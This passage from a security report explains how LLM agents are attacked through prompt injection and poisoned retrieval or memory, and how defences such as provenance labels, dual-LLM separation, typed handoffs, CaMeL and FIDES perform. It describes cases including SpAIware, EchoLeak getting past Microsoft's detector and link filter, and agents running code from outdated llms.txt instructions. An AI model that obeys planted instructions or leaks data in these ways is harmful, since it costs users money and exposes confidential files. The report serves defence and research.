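A fixed schema is less flexible than pickle. A framework's developers can't know what every application will need to save, and pickle handles many new classes without extra code. With a schema, a programmer who adds a currency field to Payment also has to decide how to load older checkpoints that lack it, including the one for O'Brien's pending payment.

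The extra work may be small for some applications, because Python developers using Agent Framework already write functions that save a component's state as a dictionary and restore it. If that dictionary held only text, numbers and lists, it wouldn't need pickle. But the framework's built-in alternative to pickle keeps checkpoints in memory, where a restart erases them, so developers who want both durable storage and a plain format have to write their own storage code.

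The invoice agent saves only a few kinds of record, so a fixed schema would be practical. An allowlist makes more sense for a general framework, provided the framework blocks unlisted classes and escapes its own markers. Neither approach checks whether the saved text is true. The note "O'Brien payments go to the new account" is a valid string, and the loader would return it to the agent's prompt unchanged.

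## Field cases and experiments on retrieved documents and agent memory

A false note about O'Brien's bank account can do harm without any class marker or constructor. It is ordinary prose that only has to be in the prompt when the model chooses which account to pay. Agent software brings old text back into the prompt through retrieval, which searches a collection of documents, and memory, which searches notes from earlier sessions.

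### How old text returns to the prompt

Both features usually find text by similarity. When the company adds a document, software splits it into passages and uses a model to turn each passage into an embedding, in this case one list of numbers for the whole passage. When the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay O'Brien, the software turns the request into an embedding too and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure treats two embeddings q and m as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

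cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The software pastes the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that retrieval ranks memories by similarity without checking whether they can be trusted. The score depends on a passage's content regardless of who wrote it, so a fraudster's sentence about paying O'Brien can score as highly as one from the bookkeeper.

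Memory also needs a way to save new text. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe a repeating cycle. Before session t, the memory system searches its current contents, Mₜ₋₁, and places what it finds in front of the user's request. After the session, it updates its contents:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here τₜ is the record of the session, including everything the tools returned, and U is whatever the system does to store it, such as extracting facts, linking notes or merging entries. If the agent read an invoice, τₜ includes the supplier's words as well as the bookkeeper's, and U processes them together.

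The agent may also rewrite the text before saving it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering, because a summary of a web page looks like one of the agent's own notes. Neither the model nor a later check can recover the source unless the framework records it separately.

### A ChatGPT memory that outlasted the conversation

In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carries details from one conversation into later ones. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows that an untrusted website or document could make ChatGPT save a memory chosen by an attacker. In the macOS app, one such memory made ChatGPT send the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server, and it kept doing so in every new conversation.

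The demonstration combined two flaws. The app could contact an outside server while displaying a reply, and outside text could cause it to store memories. OpenAI had added a check on addresses to its web version in December 2023, but the macOS app came out later without it. OpenAI fixed this leak in September 2024. It had received a report about the memory flaw in May 2024 but closed the report, classifying the flaw as a model safety issue, not a security one. After the September fix, an untrusted document could still cause the app to store memories, and Embrace The Red advised users to review theirs regularly.

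The fix blocked the leak but left the more general flaw, which was that third-party text could alter the agent's memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this should not have been possible, because the memory would presumably count as a trusted record of the user's preferences. Even without a leak, a false memory about a supplier's bank account could cause the agent to use its payment tool to send money to the wrong account.

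### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In January 2025, Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw it named EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how an outsider could send an employee an email that Copilot might later retrieve while answering a question. The email could lead Copilot to include confidential data in its answer in a form that made the employee's own software send it to an outside server, without the employee clicking anything.

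The attack got past three of Microsoft's defences: a detector for prompt injection, a filter for links in Copilot's answers, and a list of servers that the display software could contact. The detector and the filter each missed a variation in the text, and the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from elsewhere. That service was a confused deputy, much like the package service that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet.

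Once the detector had missed the email, retrieval could put a stranger's words and the company's confidential files into one prompt. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content separate from internal documents. They say Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. Excluding external messages is a stronger fix than a better detector, but it also stops Copilot from using a genuine supplier's email.

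Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June, with no evidence that anyone had exploited it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3, while the US vulnerability database lists it as 7.5. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent. With ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected it.

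In the ChatGPT demonstration, a prompt injection took data from a production AI system a year before EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral are too broad when they call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection weaponised this way. EchoLeak was unusual because the employee only had to use Copilot normally.

### Agents that followed outdated instructions

Neither case involved a known attacker. A 2026 field test reached agents working inside real companies. It used llms.txt, a file in which a website describes itself for AI agents and where software companies often include installation instructions. Researchers at Pandex looked for instructions that named software packages or web domains nobody had registered, for example because a product had changed its name. They registered some of the names and published test code that reported back when someone ran it.

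Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the first response came within four minutes, and that agents at Fortune 500 companies ran the code. The researchers found one case in which someone had already done this with real malware. According to Tom's Hardware, they checked 8,565 files and found 237 faulty references. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives 8,265 files from 6,214 domains, of which 120 pointed to unregistered names. The file totals probably differ because of a misprint in one report. The counts of 237 and 120 may both be correct, since one file can contain several faulty references.

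No prompt injection took place, because the real owner of each website had written the instructions in good faith and the agents did as intended. An injection detector would have found nothing, and a provenance label naming the software company's own website would have been correct. The fault was that a package name, like the file name in Hardy's compiler, doesn't show who controls the thing it identifies. A company could instead let its agents install only packages on an approved list.

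Deliberate attacks in these files appear to be much rarer. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) searched 584,107 files for known attack phrases and flagged ten as classic prompt injections. Only four were genuine, and technically skilled people seem to have placed them to make a point. A phrase search misses subtler attacks, so four is a minimum. Common Crawl also cites a study by the company Ahrefs in which 97% of llms.txt files were never requested. The Pandex test shows that some company agents will run code from a stranger, but it does not measure how often agents read these files or what share of agents would refuse.

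### AgentDojo and the early poisoning studies

Laboratory tests can also count refusals. The standard one is AgentDojo, published in 2024, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The agent receives an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and one of its tools returns text containing an instruction with a different aim. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the injected instruction. Researchers can therefore see when a defence blocks attacks only by preventing the agent from completing users' tasks.

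AgentDojo tests one session at a time with attacks that its designers wrote in advance. Narisetty and colleagues warn that such a benchmark measures resistance to a known list of attacks, which readers mistake for resistance to attackers. Adaptive attacks have defeated many model-level defences that did well against fixed lists.

Other researchers studied attacks through stored text. PoisonedRAG planted passages in a document collection so that a chosen question would produce a chosen answer, and AgentPoison did something similar to agents' memories and knowledge bases. Both assumed that the attacker could add entries to the store. A later attack, MINJA, only required the attacker to send the agent ordinary queries. Its developers reported that more than 95% of their attempts put the intended records into memory, and that the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory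 Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that these tests largely used idealised or controlled settings.

MINJA's two figures measure different things. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) separates them by calculating how often an attack writes its instruction to memory and how often a written instruction then influences a later session. If half of all attempts reach memory and 60% of those influence a later answer, the overall rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. That paper uses "attack success rate" for the writing step alone, while many other papers use it for the final harm.

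### From a planted sentence to a wrong payment

The most useful data on the writing step comes from *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026), which tested six recent models on the same simulated back-office job. Each run had 60 sessions, in which the agent read documents about 20 invented companies and handled requests such as paying a monthly invoice. Each run also included 30 planted items designed to make the agent use a false bank account or contact address, or send material to an outsider. Each model completed five runs, for a total of 150 planted items per model.

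Without a defence, 93% of the planted items later led Llama 4 Maverick to a wrong action, compared with 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The models differed mainly in what they saved. Llama saved something from all 108 distinct planted documents. The other five models together saved something from 12% of the documents with blunt wording, such as an order to ignore an earlier setting, but from 53% of those that simply stated, falsely, that a detail "is now" something else.

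Planted false details succeeded most often when the agent had nothing to compare them with. Among the five models most affected, they succeeded 44% to 100% of the time when the user had never supplied the detail, and 20% to 82% of the time when they contradicted something the user had said. The invoice agent is in the first situation when a new supplier has no account on file.

Caution also kept GPT-6 Luna from saving any of the eight genuine bank accounts that arrived in outside documents, so it later had to work without them.

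A planted memory only works if the agent retrieves it at the right moment. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), attacks that aimed to change an agent's actions succeeded end to end in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was closely related to the planted memory, and in at most 5% when it was about something else. A false note about O'Brien's account may therefore do nothing for weeks, then come up the next time the bookkeeper pays O'Brien.

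*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories shifted 55–67% of answers towards the attacker's target, even though the agents were more than 91% accurate without them. Memories that arrived through tool results or other agents did more damage than those from user input. Some attacks worked only when the system retrieved several records together, each plausible by itself, so a filter that examines records one at a time could miss them.

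Yang and colleagues tested memory poisoning over longer histories. They joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 task sessions and added hostile text to a single tool result. They measured only the effects in later sessions, where the text could act only through memory. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, to very different degrees. When they used a language model to adapt the hostile text to each system, attack success rose by roughly 2% to 31%.

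They also distinguish persistence, in which the original entry comes back, from propagation, in which the agent creates new poisoned entries. For example, after paying the wrong account, the invoice agent might save a note that it successfully paid O'Brien at that account. If the bookkeeper deletes the first false note, the second remains and looks like evidence from the agent's own experience.

### What a single success rate leaves out

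A low rate for one attempt can be misleading if an attacker can try again. Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025, is a good historical example. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results from tests in which an adaptive attacker used indirect prompt injection against the model in coding tasks:

| Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded at least once | Rate if each attempt were independent |
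|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The last column uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. The formula comes close to the measured result at ten attempts but is far too high at a hundred, probably because attacks almost always failed in some test scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Narisetty and colleagues describe the probability of failure as climbing towards certainty with repetition, but these figures don't establish that, since the curve could level off. Still, a developer who saw only the 4.7% would badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

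Anthropic has since released newer models, including the Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in Motwani's study, so these percentages don't describe current models. The difference between one attempt and many still matters for any model whose rate is above zero, because a fraudster can send a hundred invoices, either all to one company or one each to a hundred companies.

One successful write to an agent's memory can give an attacker many attempts, because the agent may act on the entry each time it retrieves it. Yang and colleagues therefore report one rate per run and another per task. Suppose ten agents each complete nine tasks after reading a poisoned document, and each agent makes one harmful payment. The rate per run is 100%, because every run included a harmful payment, but the rate per task is 11%, because only 10 of the 90 tasks did. A company running these agents would probably care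 more about the rate per run, because one wrong payment may be enough to cause a serious loss.

Laboratory rates also measure only what happens once an attack is under way. To estimate its own losses, the company would need to know how many hostile documents reach its agent, which no benchmark can measure. Test conditions can overstate or understate the danger. Motwani's memory system looked up entries by exact topic label, so it always retrieved a planted detail when its topic came up, whereas a similarity search might miss it. But the planted texts followed fixed templates, which a real attacker could improve.

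In *Hidden in Memory*, researchers took a sample of attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude. With each product, 24 of 25 attacks planted the intended memory. This is good evidence that the flaw was not an artefact of the test software. Because the sample included only attacks that had worked before, the result isn't a success rate for new attacks. It also covers only the writing step.

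### Recording who wrote a memory

Developers can intervene when the agent writes a memory, retrieves it or is about to act on it. Filtering by content is difficult because a genuine notice of a new bank account and a fraudulent one can be identical except for the digits. *SMSR* (2026) offers a proof that no fixed filter that looks only at content during retrieval can guarantee safety in the worst case. The proof assumes that an attacker can always write fluent text whose embedding is close to any chosen target, so it is more convincing for filters that rely on similarity scores than for filters in general. The framework should still record where a memory came from when saving it, as the paper concludes, because that information may be gone later.

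Motwani tested the effect of such records. In one condition, the framework labelled the user's own statements as trusted, and labelled anything the model wrote as untrusted if the model had already read an outside document in that session. The model could see the labels, but nothing forced it to respect them. Untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions.

In another condition, the framework enforced the labels. An untrusted memory could not start an action, and a value from the user took precedence over values from any other source. If a payment depended on an untrusted account number, the framework showed the user the number's source and asked for confirmation. It then treated an approved value as a trusted statement from the user. The simulated user approved all correct values and one in ten planted values.

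For each model, the table gives the percentage of planted items that caused a wrong action. It also gives the percentage of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user, measured in separate runs without an attacker.

| Model | Wrong actions: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Unaided successes: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
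| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

Labels alone were almost enough for four models but not for Llama or GPT-6.1 Terra. In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it chose the trusted entry. The failures came when the model had only untrusted information. When asked to act on it, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku refused every time, but Terra used it in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349. Developers who rely on visible labels would therefore have to retest them whenever they change models.

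Surprisingly, showing the labels without enforcing them hurt most models' performance more than enforcing them did. The memory system regularly merged entries on the same topic and gave each merged entry the lowest trust level and earliest expiry date of its parts. If the bookkeeper had given O'Brien's account number and an invoice later mentioned it, the merged entry became untrusted. The model would then ask the bookkeeper again, and the new answer could also be merged and become untrusted. The enforcing framework avoided this by never merging trusted entries with untrusted ones.

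The main drawback of enforcement was that it required one exchange with the user for each genuine fact that came from outside. That is reasonable for a payment to a new account, since a careful company would want someone to check the number anyway. Expiry is a cruder measure because it deletes genuine details along with planted ones. When Motwani applied it only to exact copies of tool output, it had no effect on attacks, because the harmful text survived in the model's own notes. A keyword filter on new memories also had no effect.

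Recording the source of each memory also makes repairs easier. If the company discovers that an invoice was fraudulent, the framework can remove every memory the invoice influenced, including later summaries, as long as it kept the source each time a memory was rewritten. Without those records, someone would have to find the false notes by reading them.

The zeros in the table depend on how often the user approves bad requests. Llama proposed many planted values, and its rate rose from 5% to 15% when the simulated user approved half of the bad requests instead of a tenth. Real people may do worse, since most testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved a clearly dangerous command. People may pay more attention to a prompt that names the source of a bank account than to a prompt for one of many shell commands, but Motwani did not test that on people.

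The labels can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that someone might trick a user into pasting untrusted text into a conversation. If the bookkeeper pastes a fraudulent email into the chat, the framework will record the email's account number as the bookkeeper's own statement and rank it above anything the agent learned from other documents.

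## Tests of designs that pass only restricted data types

Some designs keep outsiders' text away from the model that makes payments. A separate model reads the invoice, and ordinary software limits what that model can pass to the payment model. Provenance labels only mark where a sentence came from, so the payment model still reads it.

### Two models and a set of variables

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building an assistant from two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and controls the tools, but never reads text from outsiders. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes work between them.

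Suppose the bookkeeper asks the invoice agent to summarise O'Brien's latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply. The privileged model sees only the variable names in place of the email and its summary, so instructions in the email cannot reach it.

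The email can still corrupt the summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this pattern in which an injection cannot add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong. A computer-checked proof shows that a wrong answer is still enough to leak data. If the quarantined model reads the user's private notes together with a hostile email, it can copy the notes into a reply, which the agent then sends to the attacker. Willison has since praised CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that addresses a flaw in his pattern by checking where data may go.

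Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use. It also prevents the privileged model from basing a decision on outside text. The model could forward O'Brien's email but could not tell whether it was an invoice. Willison made one exception, allowing the quarantined model to sort text into fixed categories as long as the controller checks that the answer is exactly one of them. Later designs build on that exception.

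### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes the Dual LLM pattern as one of six patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
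|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data. | The contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the agent combines the answers. | The answer about that document |
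| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles the quarantined model's results only as variables. | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on outside data. | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply, in case the prompt itself is hostile. | The request the model made before the removal |

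In one example of map-reduce, an agent collects the month's invoices and emails them to an accounts department. An isolated model reads each file and returns only true or false to indicate whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to wrongly mark it as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent open other files.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest some looser restrictions. For a coding agent, they propose converting outside documentation into a strict format that, for example, limits function names to 30 characters. An outsider still chooses those characters, and the researchers say only that an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion.

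A strict format does not necessarily restrict content, since a JSON field can hold a whole paragraph. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a test with 649 attacks that had all worked against a single agent. When the researchers only required messages to be in JSON, 14.18% still worked. When they instead divided the agent in two and separated access to its tools, 0.31% worked. With both measures, none did.

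### Four types that may cross

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, restrict the content itself. Their quarantined model may send the privileged model only four types of data:

- integers
- floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part
- booleans, which are either true or false
- choices from a fixed list of text strings that the developer has checked

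The quarantined model can combine several of these values in a record, which Jacob and colleagues call a handoff. The developer defines the record's fields in advance, and the model provider's structured-output feature restricts the quarantined model to those fields. The quarantined model can also store free text in variables that the privileged model cannot read, as in Willison's design.

For an invoice from O'Brien, the record might be:

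```json
{
  "document_type": "invoice",
  "supplier_index": 17,
  "amount_cents": 90000,
  "due_in_days": 14,
  "asks_to_change_account": false
}
```

The document type comes from a short list, such as invoice, reminder, credit note and other. The number 17 is O'Brien's position in the company's supplier register. Ordinary code uses that number to look up the name and account on file, so neither the apostrophe nor an account number is passed on from the PDF.

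Much of the invoice's content is lost. O'Brien might write that half the order is late and that the company need only pay for the other half now. The record has no field for this, so the agent would pay in full. A developer could add a field for part payments, but only after thinking of that case. A new supplier has no position in the register. The invoice's reference number, which may contain letters, is easier to keep. The quarantined model can store it in a variable, and the payment tool can copy it into the transfer without the privileged model reading it.

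The developer also has to limit the size of the record. A long list of numbers could encode a message, so Jacob and colleagues keep lists short. A single integer with no upper limit could do the same. Many bank account numbers are integers, so the four types alone would not keep out a fraudster's account number. The record above keeps it out because the developer included no field for an account number.

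*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes a formal language for agents, has a stricter rule that accepts only values from a small fixed set, such as Booleans and category labels but not account numbers. An attacker who controls which of n possible values is passed can convey at most log₂ n bits. *Trident* (2026) uses the same measure in a working agent. The answer to whether an email contains an invoice carries one bit, and the answer to which of three known vendors sent it carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the attacker can choose from at most six combinations of answers. Trident's software rejects any question that would show the planning model an account number from the email.

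### Shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in an ordinary version and one protected by restricted types. They measured how many tasks each completed without an attack and how often attacks succeeded:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed: undefended | Tasks completed: defended | Attacks succeeded: undefended | Attacks succeeded: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
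| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent searched a simulated store for products that matched 500 requests. The attack was a customer review that tried to drive the agent away from the right product. In the defended version, the quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and on how relevant it was. The privileged model received the median of each score and the number of reviews. One hostile review can't move a median far if there are many honest ones. But the privileged model still read the rest of the product page, including the description, so this version protects against hostile reviewers but not hostile sellers.

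The scheduling agent arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The attacker posed as the other participant and asked for the user's private calendar. The defended agent's privileged model received only a list of proposed times, chosen from fixed one-hour slots, and a separate model wrote the replies. The test counted a leak only if an email contained a marker phrase from the private event descriptions. An outsider could still learn something about when the user was free, because the agent has to propose times.

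Bug reports were much harder to reduce to a record. The researchers used 180 real reports from SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of coding agents, and added an instruction to create an unrelated file. The defended agent's record gave the type of bug (from a list of about 50), the expected size of the repair, and the files and line numbers that looked relevant. A planning model used the record and a clean copy of the code to write three plans. Another model, which had read the original report, chose the best plan but could return only its number.

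Even with this help, the defended agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues think this is because the ordinary prose in a report is important for fixing the bug. They also needed considerable testing to design the record.

The zeros in the table mainly confirm that the researchers built the software correctly. Each case study used one fixed attack text, which the design already prevented from reaching the privileged model. The design would block a cleverly worded attack in the same way, which is an advantage over defences that train a model to ignore injections. The tests did not measure what an attacker could do by sending false values.

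### A false value and an injected order

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile document can lead the quarantined model to send a misleading record, but they consider this distinct from prompt injection. An injected instruction can direct the agent to do anything its tools allow, while a false value can affect only the decisions for which the developer provided a field.

Hostile text might change the amount in the invoice record from 90,000 cents to 900,000. The agent would then pay O'Brien 9,000 euros instead of 900. The text could not make the agent email the company's price list to a stranger, because no value in the record can express that request. A fraudster also could not redirect the payment to an account outside the register. The company could still lose money, so the payment tool should compare the amount with the original order.

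Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat some false values as less serious because an attacker could get the same result without an injection. For example, a job applicant who tricks a screening model into giving a high score could instead have sent an impressive CV. But a person who reads a dishonest CV sees the same claims as the model, whereas hidden text could make the model report many years of experience that appear nowhere on the visible page. Similarly, an invoice that shows the bookkeeper 900 euros could contain hidden text that makes the model record 9,000.

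False values can also leak information. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model read anything because, they argue, it cannot control actions and so can do no harm. Dongol gives a counterexample in which an agent sends an outsider either 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. If that model has also read private notes, a hostile email can make its answer depend on them, and the outsider then learns something about the notes. Developers therefore need to limit what the quarantined model reads as well as what it returns.

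*Trident* tested a similar design on 45 tasks, 43 of which let outside content decide part of the plan. With four models, its agent completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack. Attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs if the user approved every request. None succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, so the real rate depends on how carefully people read approval prompts. Of the 175 successful attacks, 148 came from tasks in which the content decided which actions to take, because there the attacker's request looked like one more item on a legitimate list.

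In half of the runs, the planning model received at least 19 to 26 bits from outside text, depending on the model used. With 19 bits, more than half a million combinations of answers are possible. The bit count puts an upper bound on how many ways an attacker can steer an agent, but not on how much harm each one does, since a single true-or-false answer can decide whether the company pays.

### Letting a short sentence through

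Three of the researchers behind type-directed privilege separation later tried a looser restriction. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets the model that reads untrusted text, the Explore Agent, send short hints in ordinary language to a Safe Agent, which has the tools and never sees the original text. The Explore Agent follows what the Safe Agent has done so far and can send a hint of up to 100 characters before each step, or 200 in one benchmark. The hint needs to supply only what the Safe Agent is missing for its next action, not summarize the whole document.

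From a hint, the invoice agent could learn that O'Brien has delivered half the order and will accept half the money, which the record could not express. But the false note "O'Brien payments go to the new account" would also fit in a hint, since it is only 38 characters long. A 100-character hint can carry up to 657 bits if each character can be any of the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard, and, more importantly, the Safe Agent reads those bits as language.

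Hu and colleagues therefore add a detector that screens each hint and a warning to the Safe Agent that hints are untrusted. They also rely on the newest models being hard to mislead with a very short injection. Their results against fixed attacks were:

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed: undefended | Tasks completed: Twin Agent | Attacks succeeded: undefended | Attacks succeeded: Twin Agent |
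|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with injections | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

Hints avoided the loss that restricted types had caused in bug fixing. The two studies used different selections of bug reports, but the contrast is large enough to be convincing. When the models could not communicate, the agent fixed no bugs. Hints worked less well in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains in the other three settings hid this drop. The DecodingTrust-Agent test had only 60 tasks, so 3.3% represents two successful attacks with each model.

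An adaptive attack on the bug-fixing agent succeeded in 11 of 232 runs, or 4.7%. The Explore Agent was easy to take over and passed on the attacker's hints in every trial. The hints got past the detector in 57 runs, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of them. The researchers repeated those 11 runs five times each, and no attack succeeded again, which suggests that success depended partly on chance. An attacker could still keep trying against a project that accepts unlimited bug reports from strangers. The researchers did not test an attacker who adjusts the hints over several turns, because of the cost.

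Developers can trade usefulness against risk by adjusting the length limit on hints. In a small test, longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more successful. With hints limited to 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent. Hu and colleagues state that the design has "no formal guarantees". As with visible provenance labels, a developer who changes the model would have to test the defence again.

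### How far the analogy with parameterised queries holds

Willison's variables are the closest match to parameterised queries. The privileged model writes a call containing `$VAR1`, as a programmer writes a query with a question mark as a placeholder. Software fills in the value after the structure is fixed. The privileged model never reads the value, so the value cannot change the call.

The typed record is more like the allowlist of column names that programmers use when a placeholder won't work than like a bound value. Outside text can select one of the options a programmer wrote but cannot add another. Unlike a bound value in a database, the selection goes into the privileged model's prompt and is meant to influence what the agent does next. Restricted types can therefore support decisions that variables cannot, but false values also matter more.

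The guarantee also depends on a small assumption about the model. Dongol proves that injections cause no additional leaks if nothing that enters the model's context acts as an instruction, and gives a typed interface as one way to meet that condition. Meeting it depends on the model as well as the interface, because no filter could protect a model that treated every value as an instruction. It is reasonable to assume that a model will not treat a number such as 17 as an instruction. Twin Agent needs the much stronger assumption that the model will not follow an instruction that an attacker writes as a sentence.

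Restricted types also take more work than placeholders. A programmer can use the same kind of placeholder for any supplier's name, but each new task may need its own record. A developer can manage this for the invoice agent but not for a general assistant, because no one can foresee every task it will be given. *Trident* lets the planning model write its own questions during the task, and ordinary software checks that each readable answer comes from a limited set.

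## Tests of designs that track where each value came from

Restricted types need a new record for almost every task. Another approach lets an agent handle any kind of value, but software tracks where each value came from and checks its origin before a tool uses it. The account number on O'Brien's PDF could then pass through the agent without reaching the payment tool. Security researchers call this information-flow control, and the idea dates from the 1970s.

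### Planning before reading the invoice

Google DeepMind's CaMeL keeps Willison's privileged and quarantined models. It adds a custom interpreter that enforces the security policies (Jing, 2026, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*). An interpreter is ordinary software that runs a program step by step.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay O'Brien's latest invoice. The privileged model sees only that request and might write this program:

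```python
invoice = get_latest_invoice("O'Brien")
details = extract(invoice, ["account", "amount"])
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

The interpreter then runs it. The first line fetches the PDF, and the second gives it to the quarantined model, which returns an account number and an amount. The third would make the payment. The steps are fixed before any model reads the invoice, so nothing in the PDF can add a step or turn the payment into an email.

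The PDF can still supply a fraudster's account number. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags when the value reaches a tool call, as Narisetty and colleagues explain. In this program, the PDF is a source of `invoice`, and the account number inherits that source because the quarantined model took it from the PDF. Suppose the company's policy accepts account numbers only from the bookkeeper or the supplier register. At the third line, the interpreter finds the PDF among the number's sources and stops before the payment tool runs. It would stop even if the number were O'Brien's real one, because the check depends on the number's source, not its digits.

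A better program would look up O'Brien's account in the register and pass it to `send_money`, which the policy allows. The amount would still come from the PDF, so the company has to decide whether to accept it, compare it with the order or ask the bookkeeper. The list of permitted readers similarly prevents leaks. If only the bookkeeper may read the file of suppliers' prices, the interpreter blocks the program from emailing it to O'Brien.

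Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, which excludes attacks that only change what the user reads, such as a misleading summary. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks with four of the models.

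### Labels that spread through a conversation

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that instead chooses each step after the previous one finishes. FIDES therefore needs a rule for how the data an agent reads affects what it may do next.

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, public or secret. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes these two-level labels as the common choice. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so a text with one untrusted sentence is untrusted as a whole.

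The labels can also list people. If W(x) is the set of people who could have written x, and R(x) the set who may read it, then for a text that combines x and y:

W(xy) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

R(xy) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

For example, the bookkeeper and the manager may read the price file, and the bookkeeper and O'Brien may read O'Brien's email. Only the bookkeeper may read a draft based on both, so the agent can't send it to O'Brien.

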